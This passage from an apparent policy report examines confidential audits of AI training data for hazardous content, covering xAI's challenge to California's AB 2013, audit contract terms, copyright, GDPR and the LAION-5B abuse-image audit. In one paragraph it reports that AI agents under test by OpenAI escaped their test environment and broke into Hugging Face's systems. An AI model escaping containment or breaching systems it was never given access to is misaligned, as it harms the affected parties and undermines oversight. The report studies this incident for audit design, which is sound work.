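| Proportions | To copy a mixture that works | The number of documents from each source, but not the reasons for the mixture |
| Size | To see how much data it lacks | The exact number of documents, to turn a rate into a count |
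| Methods for cleaning data and judging its quality | To learn what improves a model | Only the steps that removed or changed documents before the hazard filter ran |
| Hazard filter | Little commercial reason | The code, blocklist, classifier, threshold and logs |
| Licensed collections | To learn the developer's suppliers and prices | Random samples of the text, but not the price |

The hazard filter, which an auditor needs most, is probably the least valuable item to a competitor. A filter that removes weapons knowledge doesn't make a model better at anything its customers pay for, and *Deep Ignorance*, a published paper, describes the design of one. There may be a security reason to hide a blocklist, because it could help someone find dangerous papers or write text that avoids the listed words. That risk is a reason to choose reviewers carefully, but it has little to do with competition.

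### xAI v. Bonta

The most direct test of the trade-secret argument so far concerns California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It covers systems released since the start of 2022.

Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the law's 12 topics. Developers must disclose:

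- the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, what kinds of data there are and how many data points;
- whether the datasets include material protected by intellectual property rights, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal or aggregate consumer information;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data, when it collected and first used it, and whether it used synthetic data.

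The law lets developers give the size of their training data as a range and does not require a list of individual works. It exempts certain security, aircraft and national defence systems. It has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

Cleaning is the only topic relevant to a claim about filtering. A developer could probably cover it in a sentence as brief as the one OpenAI published about gpt-oss, without giving a residual rate or a test result.

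xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, it says, reveals no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued.

#### Three constitutional arguments

The trade-secret argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. xAI argues that the core of a trade secret is the right to exclude others, and that compulsory publication ends that right completely. California offers no payment. xAI adds that it began building its datasets in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and could not have expected to lose their secrecy.

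That last point has some merit. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that whether a law counts as a taking depends on what confidentiality the owner could reasonably expect under the laws in force when it developed the information. A law that reaches back to 2022 is therefore easier to challenge as a taking than one that applies only to future models.

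xAI's next argument is that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It wants judges to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. It also argues that the law would fail an easier test, because consumers care how a model performs and only competitors could use details of its datasets.

Finally, xAI calls AB 2013 unconstitutionally vague. The law does not define "dataset", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages.

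#### Why the judge refused

District Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026, because he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three arguments. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) covers his reasons in detail.

Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and its complaint acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

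The speech argument came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as likely commercial speech, which gets less protection. The state then had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data. He also found too little evidence so far on whether the law demands too much, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this argument later. On xAI's vagueness argument, he noted that the company's complaint uses the word "dataset" throughout without apparent difficulty.

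The ruling leaves room for a better-prepared trade-secret claim. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries without suing, and Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts those summaries as sufficient, xAI will probably have to explain why complying would harm it more than it harmed them.

#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. xAI argued in its briefs that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replied that xAI had still not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

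*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

The court had not published a decision as of November 28. It is considering only whether to temporarily block enforcement, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it rules. Developers have to post their summaries in the meantime.

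A broad win for xAI on free speech grounds could affect much more than dataset summaries. Whitmer and Rashkovich warn in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that companies could use the same argument against California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which require developers to publish safety information. Whitmer and Rashkovich are not neutral, because they filed a brief supporting California.

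### Public summaries in Europe

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under its preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so that developers can protect trade secrets. The only such allowance in California's law is the term "high-level".

The European Commission's template for the training data summary, published in July 2025, is a compromise between disclosure and trade secrecy. Developers give the amount of text in very broad ranges, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. They name large public datasets and list the top 10% of scraped domain names by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. They can say that they have licensed collections from rightsholders without naming the rightsholders.

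The template also asks for a general description of how the developer removed illegal content, without details that would reveal trade secrets. But a virology paper is legal, so a developer could complete this part without mentioning a filter for weapons knowledge.

The AI Act also has a confidential channel. Many developers must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, including details of where the data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it. Officials who receive this documentation must protect trade secrets. The documentation is closer to what a safety auditor needs, but it is the developer's own description of the data, which the Act does not entitle independent auditors to see.

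### What these disputes mean for a confidential audit

A confidential inspection puts trade secrets at much less risk than the Californian and European summaries, which are both public. Parts of xAI's motion support such an inspection. xAI complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential. It suggests that reports from outside certifiers who test models would help consumers more than information about datasets. To show that courts recognise trade secrets in training data, it cites an order in Tremblay v. OpenAI, where authors' representatives inspected OpenAI's data under confidentiality rules.

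A developer could still object to a law requiring audits. xAI relies on Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), where the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms. A developer might make the same claim about auditors. But the Court also wrote that government health and safety inspections are generally not takings, and an audit law could follow that model. A voluntary audit avoids the problem because the developer has consented.

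Bernal's demand for specifics would help in negotiating either kind. The developer could list each item it wants to protect instead of declaring the whole corpus secret. For each item, it could state who could exploit it and propose a way for the auditor to check it safely.

### The terms of an audit agreement

Auditors can borrow from the detailed confidentiality rules that courts have written for AI companies. One example is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which Magistrate Judge Wang signed in cases that the Authors Guild and other writers had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The order leaves training data to a separate protocol, but most of its terms would suit a corpus audit.

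#### Reviewers who also work for competitors

The order allows each side up to three outside experts for source code. Before an expert sees the most sensitive material, the side hiring them has to investigate their ties to the other side's direct competitors. Anyone who has worked for or advised such a competitor, or expects to, fails the check. A "direct competitor" is any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public.

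Applying this rule to safety audits would exclude many of the most qualified people. METR, for example, has examined models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Experience with several companies helps an auditor recognise a weak data filter, but it also worries developers, because the auditor might unintentionally carry a good idea from one client to the next.

The order's alternative for experts who fail the check would work better. The side hiring the expert can disclose the expert's name and explain the problem, and the other side then has ten days to ask the court to block the appointment. An audit contract could give the developer the same ten days to object to a named reviewer and let an arbitrator decide. The auditor could also assign different people to competing developers, as accounting firms do, and agree not to sell advice on choosing training data.

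California voids most non-compete agreements, so a ban on auditors joining a competitor after the audit may not be enforceable there. In Whyte, a company argued that a former employee would inevitably use its secrets in his new job, but the court refused to block the job on that basis. Developers in California have good reason to be strict about which auditors they admit, because they have little control over where those auditors work afterward.

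#### Limits on questions

A recent inquiry shows the terms a leading developer has accepted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

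Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the breach and list its terms:

- The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices.
- They could address only seven questions, agreed in advance.
- They could not query the main model involved.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally, so it may have been reluctant to give outsiders access. But the restriction kept the investigators from testing for themselves how the model would behave in a similar situation. A corpus audit would have the same limitation if auditors could read the data filter's logs but not run the filter.

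Six days could be enough for a narrow audit. Three people working eight hours a day would have 144 hours in total, enough to read 8,640 documents at one a minute. If they found nothing hazardous, up to about 139,000 hazardous documents could still remain in a corpus of 400 million. If a language model graded documents first, they could work through the sample of 300,000 described earlier with about 50 hours of expert reading. They would have less time for anything unexpected.

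Agreeing on questions in advance protects the developer from auditors who go looking for commercial information, but it also keeps auditors from following up on surprising results. For example, if the agreed question is whether the filter works on English text, auditors who notice that it removed nothing in Chinese couldn't ask why. To allow for this, the contract could reserve a day or two for follow-up questions about hazardous text and require the developer to give a written reason for each refusal.

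#### Notes and licensed data

People who receive material under the New York order may use it only for the lawsuit, not for any commercial or competitive purpose. The order does not restrict what they already knew or lawfully learned elsewhere. Auditors should insist on this exception, since a researcher who studies data filters could otherwise be accused of stealing an idea that was in a published paper.

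Recipients must return or destroy the material within 60 days of the end of the case and certify that they have done so. Lawyers and experts may keep archival copies of their own work, which remain confidential. An audit has no final judgment from which to count the 60 days, so the contract needs to set a date for return or destruction. It should also allow for a later dispute, because if the developer denies a finding after the auditor has destroyed the notes, nobody can check who is right. A neutral third party could hold a sealed copy of the notes for a few years.

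Parties to another lawsuit may also subpoena those notes. The order requires anyone who receives such a subpoena for confidential material to notify the company that supplied the material, so that the company can object. Developers facing copyright claims will probably want the same promise from an auditor.

The developer may have promised the owner of a licensed collection not to show the data to anyone. Under the order, the company must notify the owner and describe the request, and it may hand over the information if the owner does not object within 14 days. An auditor could ask the developer to send these notices well before the visit. Future licences could allow confidential safety audits.

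#### What the developer may redact

Developers want to review an audit report before publication because neither they nor a court can undo a leak, such as one that shows a rival which archive a company licensed. Damages are hard to calculate, and a small non-profit auditor could not pay them. A court can hold someone in contempt for wilfully breaking a protective order, but an auditor who breaks a private contract usually faces only a lawsuit after the harm is done.

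Auditors worry that redaction can strip a finding of its useful details. Suppose they discover that a filter missed 40% of the hazardous papers in a licensed collection of Russian journals. The developer could call the supplier, the language and the percentage confidential. The auditors could then report only that the filter performed less well on some data, which is true of every filter.

The Hugging Face terms would allow any non-public information to be redacted. Almost everything an auditor learns about a private corpus is non-public, so this would cover every finding, including the residual rate.

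The New York order sets a higher standard. A company can use the most restrictive labels only for material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm that no milder measure could avoid. It may label only the sensitive portion of a document. The other side can challenge a label at any time, the two sides must discuss it within a week, and a judge decides if they cannot agree. An audit contract could use the same standard, with an arbitrator in place of the judge.

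The contract should also name the results that the developer can never redact. For a filtering claim, these would include the sample size, the number of hazardous documents found, the upper bound on the residual rate and the filter's recall. None of these reveals a source or the data mixture. In the Russian journals example, the auditors could publish the 40% figure and describe the collection only as "one licensed source".

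Some findings will still have to stay secret, and the auditor needs the right to tell readers when something has been withheld. California's SB 53 provides a model. It lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. An auditor could also state whether the withheld material would change the conclusion. A statement such as "the developer withheld the name of one source" would give a competitor very little information, though a developer may object that even this reveals something.

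These rights are of little use if the developer can delay the report forever or cancel it. The contract could give the developer ten business days to propose redactions, after which the auditor may publish. The two sides could also announce the audit before it begins, so that outsiders would notice if no report appeared.

No confidentiality clause should stop an auditor from reporting a crime. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The EU directive has an exception for people who expose wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Stating these protections in the contract would spare an auditor from working them out after finding something alarming.

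## Copyright, personal data and material that is unlawful or dangerous to show

An audit contract binds the developer and the auditor, but other people have rights over what is in a corpus. An author may object to copying, and a patient may object to strangers reading a post about an illness. Some of the images that web crawlers collect are illegal for almost anyone to possess. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA accepted that evaluators sometimes need a developer's data, "subject to intellectual property, privacy, and security protections". Those protections rule out some kinds of inspection and make others less informative.

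### Copyright

#### What an audit could give a plaintiff

Goldman reported that Stella Biderman thinks AI companies keep quiet about pretraining partly because of copyright risk. That caution is understandable, because under recent rulings a developer's liability can depend heavily on where it got its copies of copyrighted works.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training a language model on books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. But he did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that such copying will often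 be illegal.

In September 2026, the first appeals court to consider AI training held that the legal search company Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the decision leaves the larger question about chatbots open because Ross's tool did not generate text.

An auditor looking for weapons knowledge could easily find evidence of piracy. Suppose the auditor samples 300,000 documents from a corpus of 400 million and notes in passing that 12 of them are pirated books. The estimate for the whole corpus would then be 16,000 pirated books, which would cost $48 million at the Anthropic settlement's rate of $3,000 per book.

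In the United States, authors could probably obtain those notes through discovery or a subpoena, and a private promise of confidentiality does not override either. American law protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but a safety audit has a different purpose.

Legal protection for reports commissioned through lawyers can be narrow. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant write a report on the breach. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. A court could order an AI developer to hand over a safety audit run through its lawyers for the same reason.

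Courts do not seem to have ruled on notes from an audit of training data. The closest comment is a warning in National Law Review that the records companies keep of how they source data are discoverable in later litigation.

An audit adds less to the developer's risk when authors have already sued, because they can often inspect the training data themselves, as the authors in Tremblay did. An audit report would be more useful to authors who have not sued, because they need some facts to start a case. A Senate bill described in Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* would give them another way to get those facts, by letting copyright owners use subpoenas to learn which works a developer trained on.

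Copyright risk is greatest when auditors read documents and write down what they saw. Counts and cryptographic proofs give a plaintiff much less to use. In a secure room, the auditor could record each source under a code such as "source 17" and leave the key to the codes with the developer. The auditor could then write that source 17 skipped the filter without revealing that it is, say, a pirate library. A court could still order the developer to produce the key, but the auditor would not have compiled a list of infringing works. However, readers of the report could not tell whether an important source is missing.

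The contract's date for destroying notes matters here too, because destroying them once a lawsuit is likely could be unlawful.

Legislators could offer stronger protection. To encourage doctors to report mistakes, US law has since 2005 barred most malpractice suits from using reports that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations. Patients' lawyers can still get the original medical records. A similar rule for safety audits could protect the auditor's notes but leave the training data open to discovery, so that developers could not use an audit to hide infringement.

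#### Whether the auditor may copy the text

Reading a document on a screen does not normally infringe copyright, but a computer makes copies when it loads, indexes or extracts text. An American auditor would rely on fair use, and could cite a 2015 ruling that let Google scan millions of books for a search engine because the engine served a different purpose from the books and did not compete with them (Lee, 2025, *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win*). A program that checks text for hazards doesn't compete with the text either.

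The Ross decision is a reason for care because the court held that intermediate copying is justified only when someone needs it to reach the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect. The court added that "ease is not a justification for copying", as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. An auditor can make a good argument that copying is necessary, since the facts and methods that make a document hazardous are unprotected and nobody can find them without processing the text. That argument would be weaker if the auditor took away a copy of the whole corpus when inspecting it in a secure room would have been enough.

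EU law deals with automated analysis more directly. A 2019 directive allows text and data mining, which it defines broadly enough to include running a classifier over a corpus. Research organisations may mine any text they can lawfully access if the purpose is scientific research. Others may mine such text unless the copyright owner has reserved the right to do so.

In 2024, a Hamburg court applied the research exception to copyright to LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI. LAION had downloaded a photographer's picture to check whether it matched its caption. An auditor does something similar when checking a document.

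The European exceptions still leave two gaps. An auditor may not have "lawful access" to a pirated book, even if the developer hands it over. A publisher that has reserved its rights to keep AI companies away may also have excluded commercial auditors.

Under both legal systems, the safest approach is for the auditor to work on copies already on the developer's machines and make no lasting new ones. Secure rooms and remote queries are therefore safer than sending the auditor a sample. An index built for exact search may contain the whole text in compressed form, so the developer should build it and delete it after the audit.

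US law probably still forbids researchers from getting around encryption for good-faith AI research that is not about security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. An invited auditor should therefore ask the developer for readable text.

#### Licensed collections

Letting an auditor read a licensed collection can breach the developer's licence, even when copyright law would allow the copying. Few of these licences are public, so outsiders can't tell how many permit third-party inspection.

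Developers and publishers also have a new reason to keep licence terms private. The Ross court counted harm to a developing market for training licences when it assessed fair use, and Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) warns that licence terms may become evidence in fair use cases.

Until licences allow audits, the developer's own staff can run the auditor's program on a closed collection and release the counts. The auditor's experts could not read the flagged documents, so they could not remove false alarms from the total. At the error rate in the earlier sampling example, false alarms would make up about 99% of that total. The auditor should report the count for such a collection separately instead of adding it to the others.

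### Personal data

Web crawlers collect personal data because people write about themselves and each other on social media, forums and blogs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers names and photographs as well as details that identify someone indirectly. It applies to the personal data in a corpus even if most of the text contains none.

The most relevant guidance is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators. The EDPB adopted the guidelines in July 2026 as a draft for public comment, so details may change. The guidelines acknowledge that a developer may struggle to determine whose data it has collected. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this acknowledgement but says the requirements do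 not always take the difficulty into account.

#### The auditor's role

Reading personal data counts as processing under the GDPR, so the regulation applies to an auditor who reads a forum post in a secure room, even if the auditor copies nothing.

The auditor's duties depend on whether the law treats them as a controller, who decides why and how to process the data, or a processor, who follows a controller's instructions. In applying this distinction to web scraping, the EDPB says that a contractor who builds a dataset to a developer's documented instructions may be a processor, while two organisations that set the aims and methods together are joint controllers. Regulators judge an organisation's role by what it does, even if its contract labels it differently.

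By that reasoning, an auditor who decides what counts as hazardous and how to look for it is probably a controller, alone or jointly with the developer. Calling the auditor a processor would simplify the legal work, but the developer would then have to direct the audit, which would make the audit's independence doubtful.

#### A legal basis for reading

A controller needs a legal basis to process personal data, and asking everyone in a web corpus for consent is impossible. Private companies usually rely on "legitimate interest". The interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

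A safety auditor should be able to meet the first condition. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB suggested that improving threat detection in an information system could be a legitimate interest, and checking a corpus for weapons knowledge is at least as serious a purpose.

The necessity requirement restricts the audit more, because the auditor has to use a less intrusive method if an equally effective one exists. An audit is therefore much easier to justify if a language model grades the sample and experts read only the documents it flags than if people read everything.

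For the balancing test, the auditor could point out that only a few reviewers read the documents, under confidentiality rules, and that they take no text away. The EDPB also recommends checking random samples of scraped data for accuracy before training, so regulators already expect developers to read samples.

The GDPR forbids processing information about someone's health, religion, politics or sex life unless a specific exception applies. A biology audit will tend to concentrate health information, because patients describing an infection use some of the same words as papers on hazardous biology. The EDPB thinks an EU court ruling about search engines, GC and Others, may help developers who collect such data incidentally and try to avoid doing so. It calls for a case-by-case analysis, which an auditor would also need to do.

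The controller must normally inform the people whose data it processes. When that would take disproportionate effort, it can publish a notice instead. An auditor could include the notice in its announcement of the audit.

#### Why removing names is not enough

A developer could offer the auditor a copy of the corpus with personal details removed. Software can recognise phone numbers and social security numbers by their format, but names are harder because a word like "Rose" can be a person or a flower. In a hypothetical corpus that mentions people a billion times, software that catches 99% of the mentions would miss ten million.

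The software could also blank out laboratory terms named after people, such as "Gram stain" and "Petri dish", and so hinder searches. OpenAI's redactions of the ChatGPT conversations hindered searches too.

Removing every name would still leave people identifiable. In *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), Iceland's Data Protection Authority explains that data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual. For example, "The only vet on the island caught anthrax in 2014" can identify a person without naming them. Much of the training text is also still online, so anyone can search for a sentence and find the original page with the name on it.

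The September 2025 EU court ruling in EDPS v SRB may make inspection easier. The court held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. The EDPB's new guidelines on anonymisation take this ruling into account, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's privacy regulator, the IDPC.

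There is a stronger case for treating documents with names removed as no longer personal data when an auditor reads them on an isolated computer and leaves with no text than when the auditor receives a file at home. But the auditor can still remember a striking story and look it up later. It would be safer to treat the documents as personal data and remove names as an extra precaution.

### Material that is illegal to possess

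Images of child sexual abuse pose a harder problem, because looking at them is illegal even in a secure room. In the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), the Stanford researcher David Thiel said the law did not allow people to search datasets for such images. People had long suspected that LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion image links and captions, linked to abuse images, but nobody had measured how many.

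#### The audit of LAION-5B

Developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found a way to examine the dataset without viewing any abuse images. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) His audit went roughly like this:

1. He picked the images that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe and sent their links to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service fetches an image, computes its fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
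2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully view such images. They confirmed the matches or rejected them as errors.
3. He searched LAION-5B for images with vectors close to those of the confirmed ones. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. For images without a match, he used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which can flag abuse images that nobody has catalogued. C3P checked the highest-scoring ones.
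5. He compared hashes in LAION's own records with exact hashes of known images from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the main US organisation for reporting abuse images.

Thiel had to choose which images to check with PhotoDNA because it accepted only about five queries a second. Checking all 5.8 billion at that speed would have taken 37 years. He identified 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts validated 1,008, as 404 Media reported.

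These figures are minimums. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, but the images behind them may still have been online when developers trained their models. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

#### What exact matching missed

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024. According to *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024), LAION obtained 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images. It compared these hashes and a list from Thiel with those it had computed in early 2023 for LAION-5B, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them.

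LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only links to exact copies of images on the charities' lists. LAION matched exact hashes, so it would have missed abuse images that had been resized or compressed, and any the charities had never seen.

Exact matching can miss a lot of material, as LAION's own figures show. The two charities' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list of 3,114 hashes, which he had compiled partly with fingerprints that still match after small changes to an image.

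The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) later audited NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. C3P's staff could view the images, so they combined automatic matching with manual review. According to C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, they found nearly 680 images that they knew or suspected showed abuse or other harmful material involving minors. They did not search for abuse images that were new to C3P.

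A developer could let an authorised charity do the same with a private corpus. The charity would supply its fingerprints, the developer's machines would compute the matches, and the charity would review them. This check is good evidence about known images but weak for other images.

Border officers in Britain use a similar method on travellers' phones. A scan takes about 15 seconds and alerts the officer to known abuse images without showing them, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The scan does not detect images that are not in the police database.

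An audit agreement should also cover who hears about a finding first. LAION complains that it learned of Thiel's report from Bloomberg, one day before publication, and that this delayed its response while the links were still public.

#### Laws for approved testers

In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for certain offences. These include possessing indecent images of children and possessing a written guide to abusing them, so the section is relevant to text as well as images. Ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

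The section covers testing whether technology can create illegal material or was made or adapted to do so, and activities connected with such a test. It protects nobody until ministers make regulations. It might cover opening an image dataset to find out why a model produces abuse images. It probably would not cover an audit that only checked whether a data filter had worked, unless the regulations say otherwise.

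In the United States, Senator Cornyn sponsored the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would have a federal agency write voluntary practices for screening training data for known abuse images. AI companies that followed them would get limited protection from liability. BillTrack50's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as in committee since July 2025.

Legal uncertainty already discourages testing. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that a member of Thorn's staff said the organisation would test more models if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky. Some people fear that offenders would pose as testers, and the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn suggested limiting legal protection to a company's employees and contractors. This would cover an auditor hired by the developer, but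 might not cover one sent by a regulator or a foundation.

### Text that is dangerous to collect

Most hazardous biology text is legal to read, and much of it is on the open web. An audit is risky because it gathers that text in one place. The numbers from the earlier invented example, in which the filter discarded 5 million documents and kept 400 million, show the effect:

| Collection | Hazardous share | Documents to read per hazardous one |
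|---|---|---|
| Retained set | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| Raw data | 0.026% | 3,900 |
| Discarded set | 2% | 50 |
| Hits confirmed by experts | 100% | 1 |

Someone looking for weapons knowledge would have to read about 80 times less text in the discarded set than in the raw data. With the experts' list, they would not need to search at all. A blocklist is less dangerous, but it still indicates what to search for.

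Thiel ran into this problem when he tried to get LAION-5B cleaned. The dataset's public change log would have shown which links LAION removed, giving readers a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other links, most of them harmless. If a reader compares the two versions now, roughly one in 29,000 of the removed links is suspect.

A developer that publishes a filtered version of a public text corpus faces the same risk, because anyone can compare the two versions to find the documents that were removed. The more precise the filter, the more useful those documents are to an attacker. The developer could also remove some harmless documents to make the comparison less useful, but it would lose some good training data.

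Publishing hashes instead of the documents can still reveal which public documents are in the dataset, because an attacker could hash every page of a web crawl and look for matches. A secret value mixed into each hash, like the nonces in a commitment, prevents this.

An auditor may also face criminal liability. In Britain, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. The new defence for technology testers does not cover this offence, so an auditor should discuss the plan with the authorities before compiling a list.

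#### Vetted reviewers

The most direct precaution is to let only vetted people read the hits. They can judge whether a document would really help someone make a weapon, and that judgment is the best evidence an audit can produce. They can work in a secure room and leave the list of hits there. The developer can also divide the documents among them so that no one reads every part of a protocol.

But few people have both the expertise and the clearance, and many of them work for governments or have worked for AI companies. Outsiders can't repeat their judgements. If a government supplies all the reviewers, foreign readers may doubt the result. A second team from another institution could judge a random sample of the hits without seeing the first team's answers, and the auditor could publish how often the two teams agreed.

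#### Harmless stand-ins

Auditors can avoid dangerous text by testing a filter on similar but safe material. *Deep Ignorance* used proxy knowledge, and the PySyft trial used a soil bacterium. Anyone can then examine the test documents and repeat the experiment.

The result of a test on stand-in text, such as textbook passages about common microbes, applies to real hazards only if the filter treats both kinds of text alike. It may not, because textbooks use standard language, while a dangerous document might be a badly scanned foreign report. A developer that knows the stand-ins could also tune its filter to them.

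A small classified test would help check whether a filter's performance on stand-ins is a fair guide to its performance on hazardous documents. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the stand-ins, and a government laboratory then runs it on 100 hazardous documents. If it catches 95 of them, its recall on such documents is probably between 89% and 98%, which is consistent with the stand-in result. If it catches only 60, the stand-ins were misleading. The laboratory could publish the number caught without revealing the documents.

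#### Summary-only results

The safest report contains only totals, such as "between 1,000 and 5,000 hazardous documents remain". An attacker learns almost nothing from it. But readers cannot tell how dangerous or how varied those documents are, and they cannot challenge the auditor's definition of "hazardous".

An auditor can recover some of this information by reporting hits in broad groups, such as how much specialist help a document gives and how many copies the corpus contains. Groups with only one or two documents could point an attacker to a particular paper, so the auditor should merge them with others. A government biosecurity agency could receive the full report and state publicly whether the summary is fair.

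### When one duty conflicts with another

#### Deleting data and keeping it for the auditor

An auditor wants the developer to keep everything, including the documents that the filter removed, but privacy regulators want personal data deleted or anonymised as soon as possible. The EDPB lists this among the ways to reduce the risks of scraping, and individuals can ask a developer to erase data about them.

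OpenAI faced a similar conflict in May 2025, when the court in New York ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had asked it to erase. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that in October the court approved an agreement that ended the duty to save new conversations and excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. They advise companies to set disputed data apart instead of destroying it. Without a court order, a European developer undergoing a voluntary audit would find it harder to refuse a request for erasure.

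Even a few deletions can spoil a sample, because a cautious auditor counts each missing document as hazardous. In the earlier example, ten gaps raised the upper bound more than fivefold. Deleting about 13,000 documents from a corpus of 400 million would be enough to cause that many gaps.

Merkle trees partly solve this problem. The developer can delete a document and its nonce but keep its hash in the tree, so the proofs for the other documents still work. Without the nonce, nobody can check a guess at the deleted text against the hash. Before each deletion, the developer could run the frozen filter on the document and log the score, so the auditor could judge whether the missing documents were likely to be hazardous. The auditor would have to trust those scores unless an enclave had produced them.

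Hashes can help find illegal links even after data has been deleted. LAION deleted data after Thiel's report and, according to Hendrix, cited the GDPR's right to erasure. It later found the illegal links using hashes it had computed the year before.

Copyright law can also give a developer reason to delete data. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) explains that the judge in Bartz considered Anthropic's permanent library of books separately from the training of its models. A developer can therefore be liable for keeping pirated files even if training on them was fair use. In the settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded. An auditor who needs such files should examine them before the developer destroys them.

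#### Openness and secrecy

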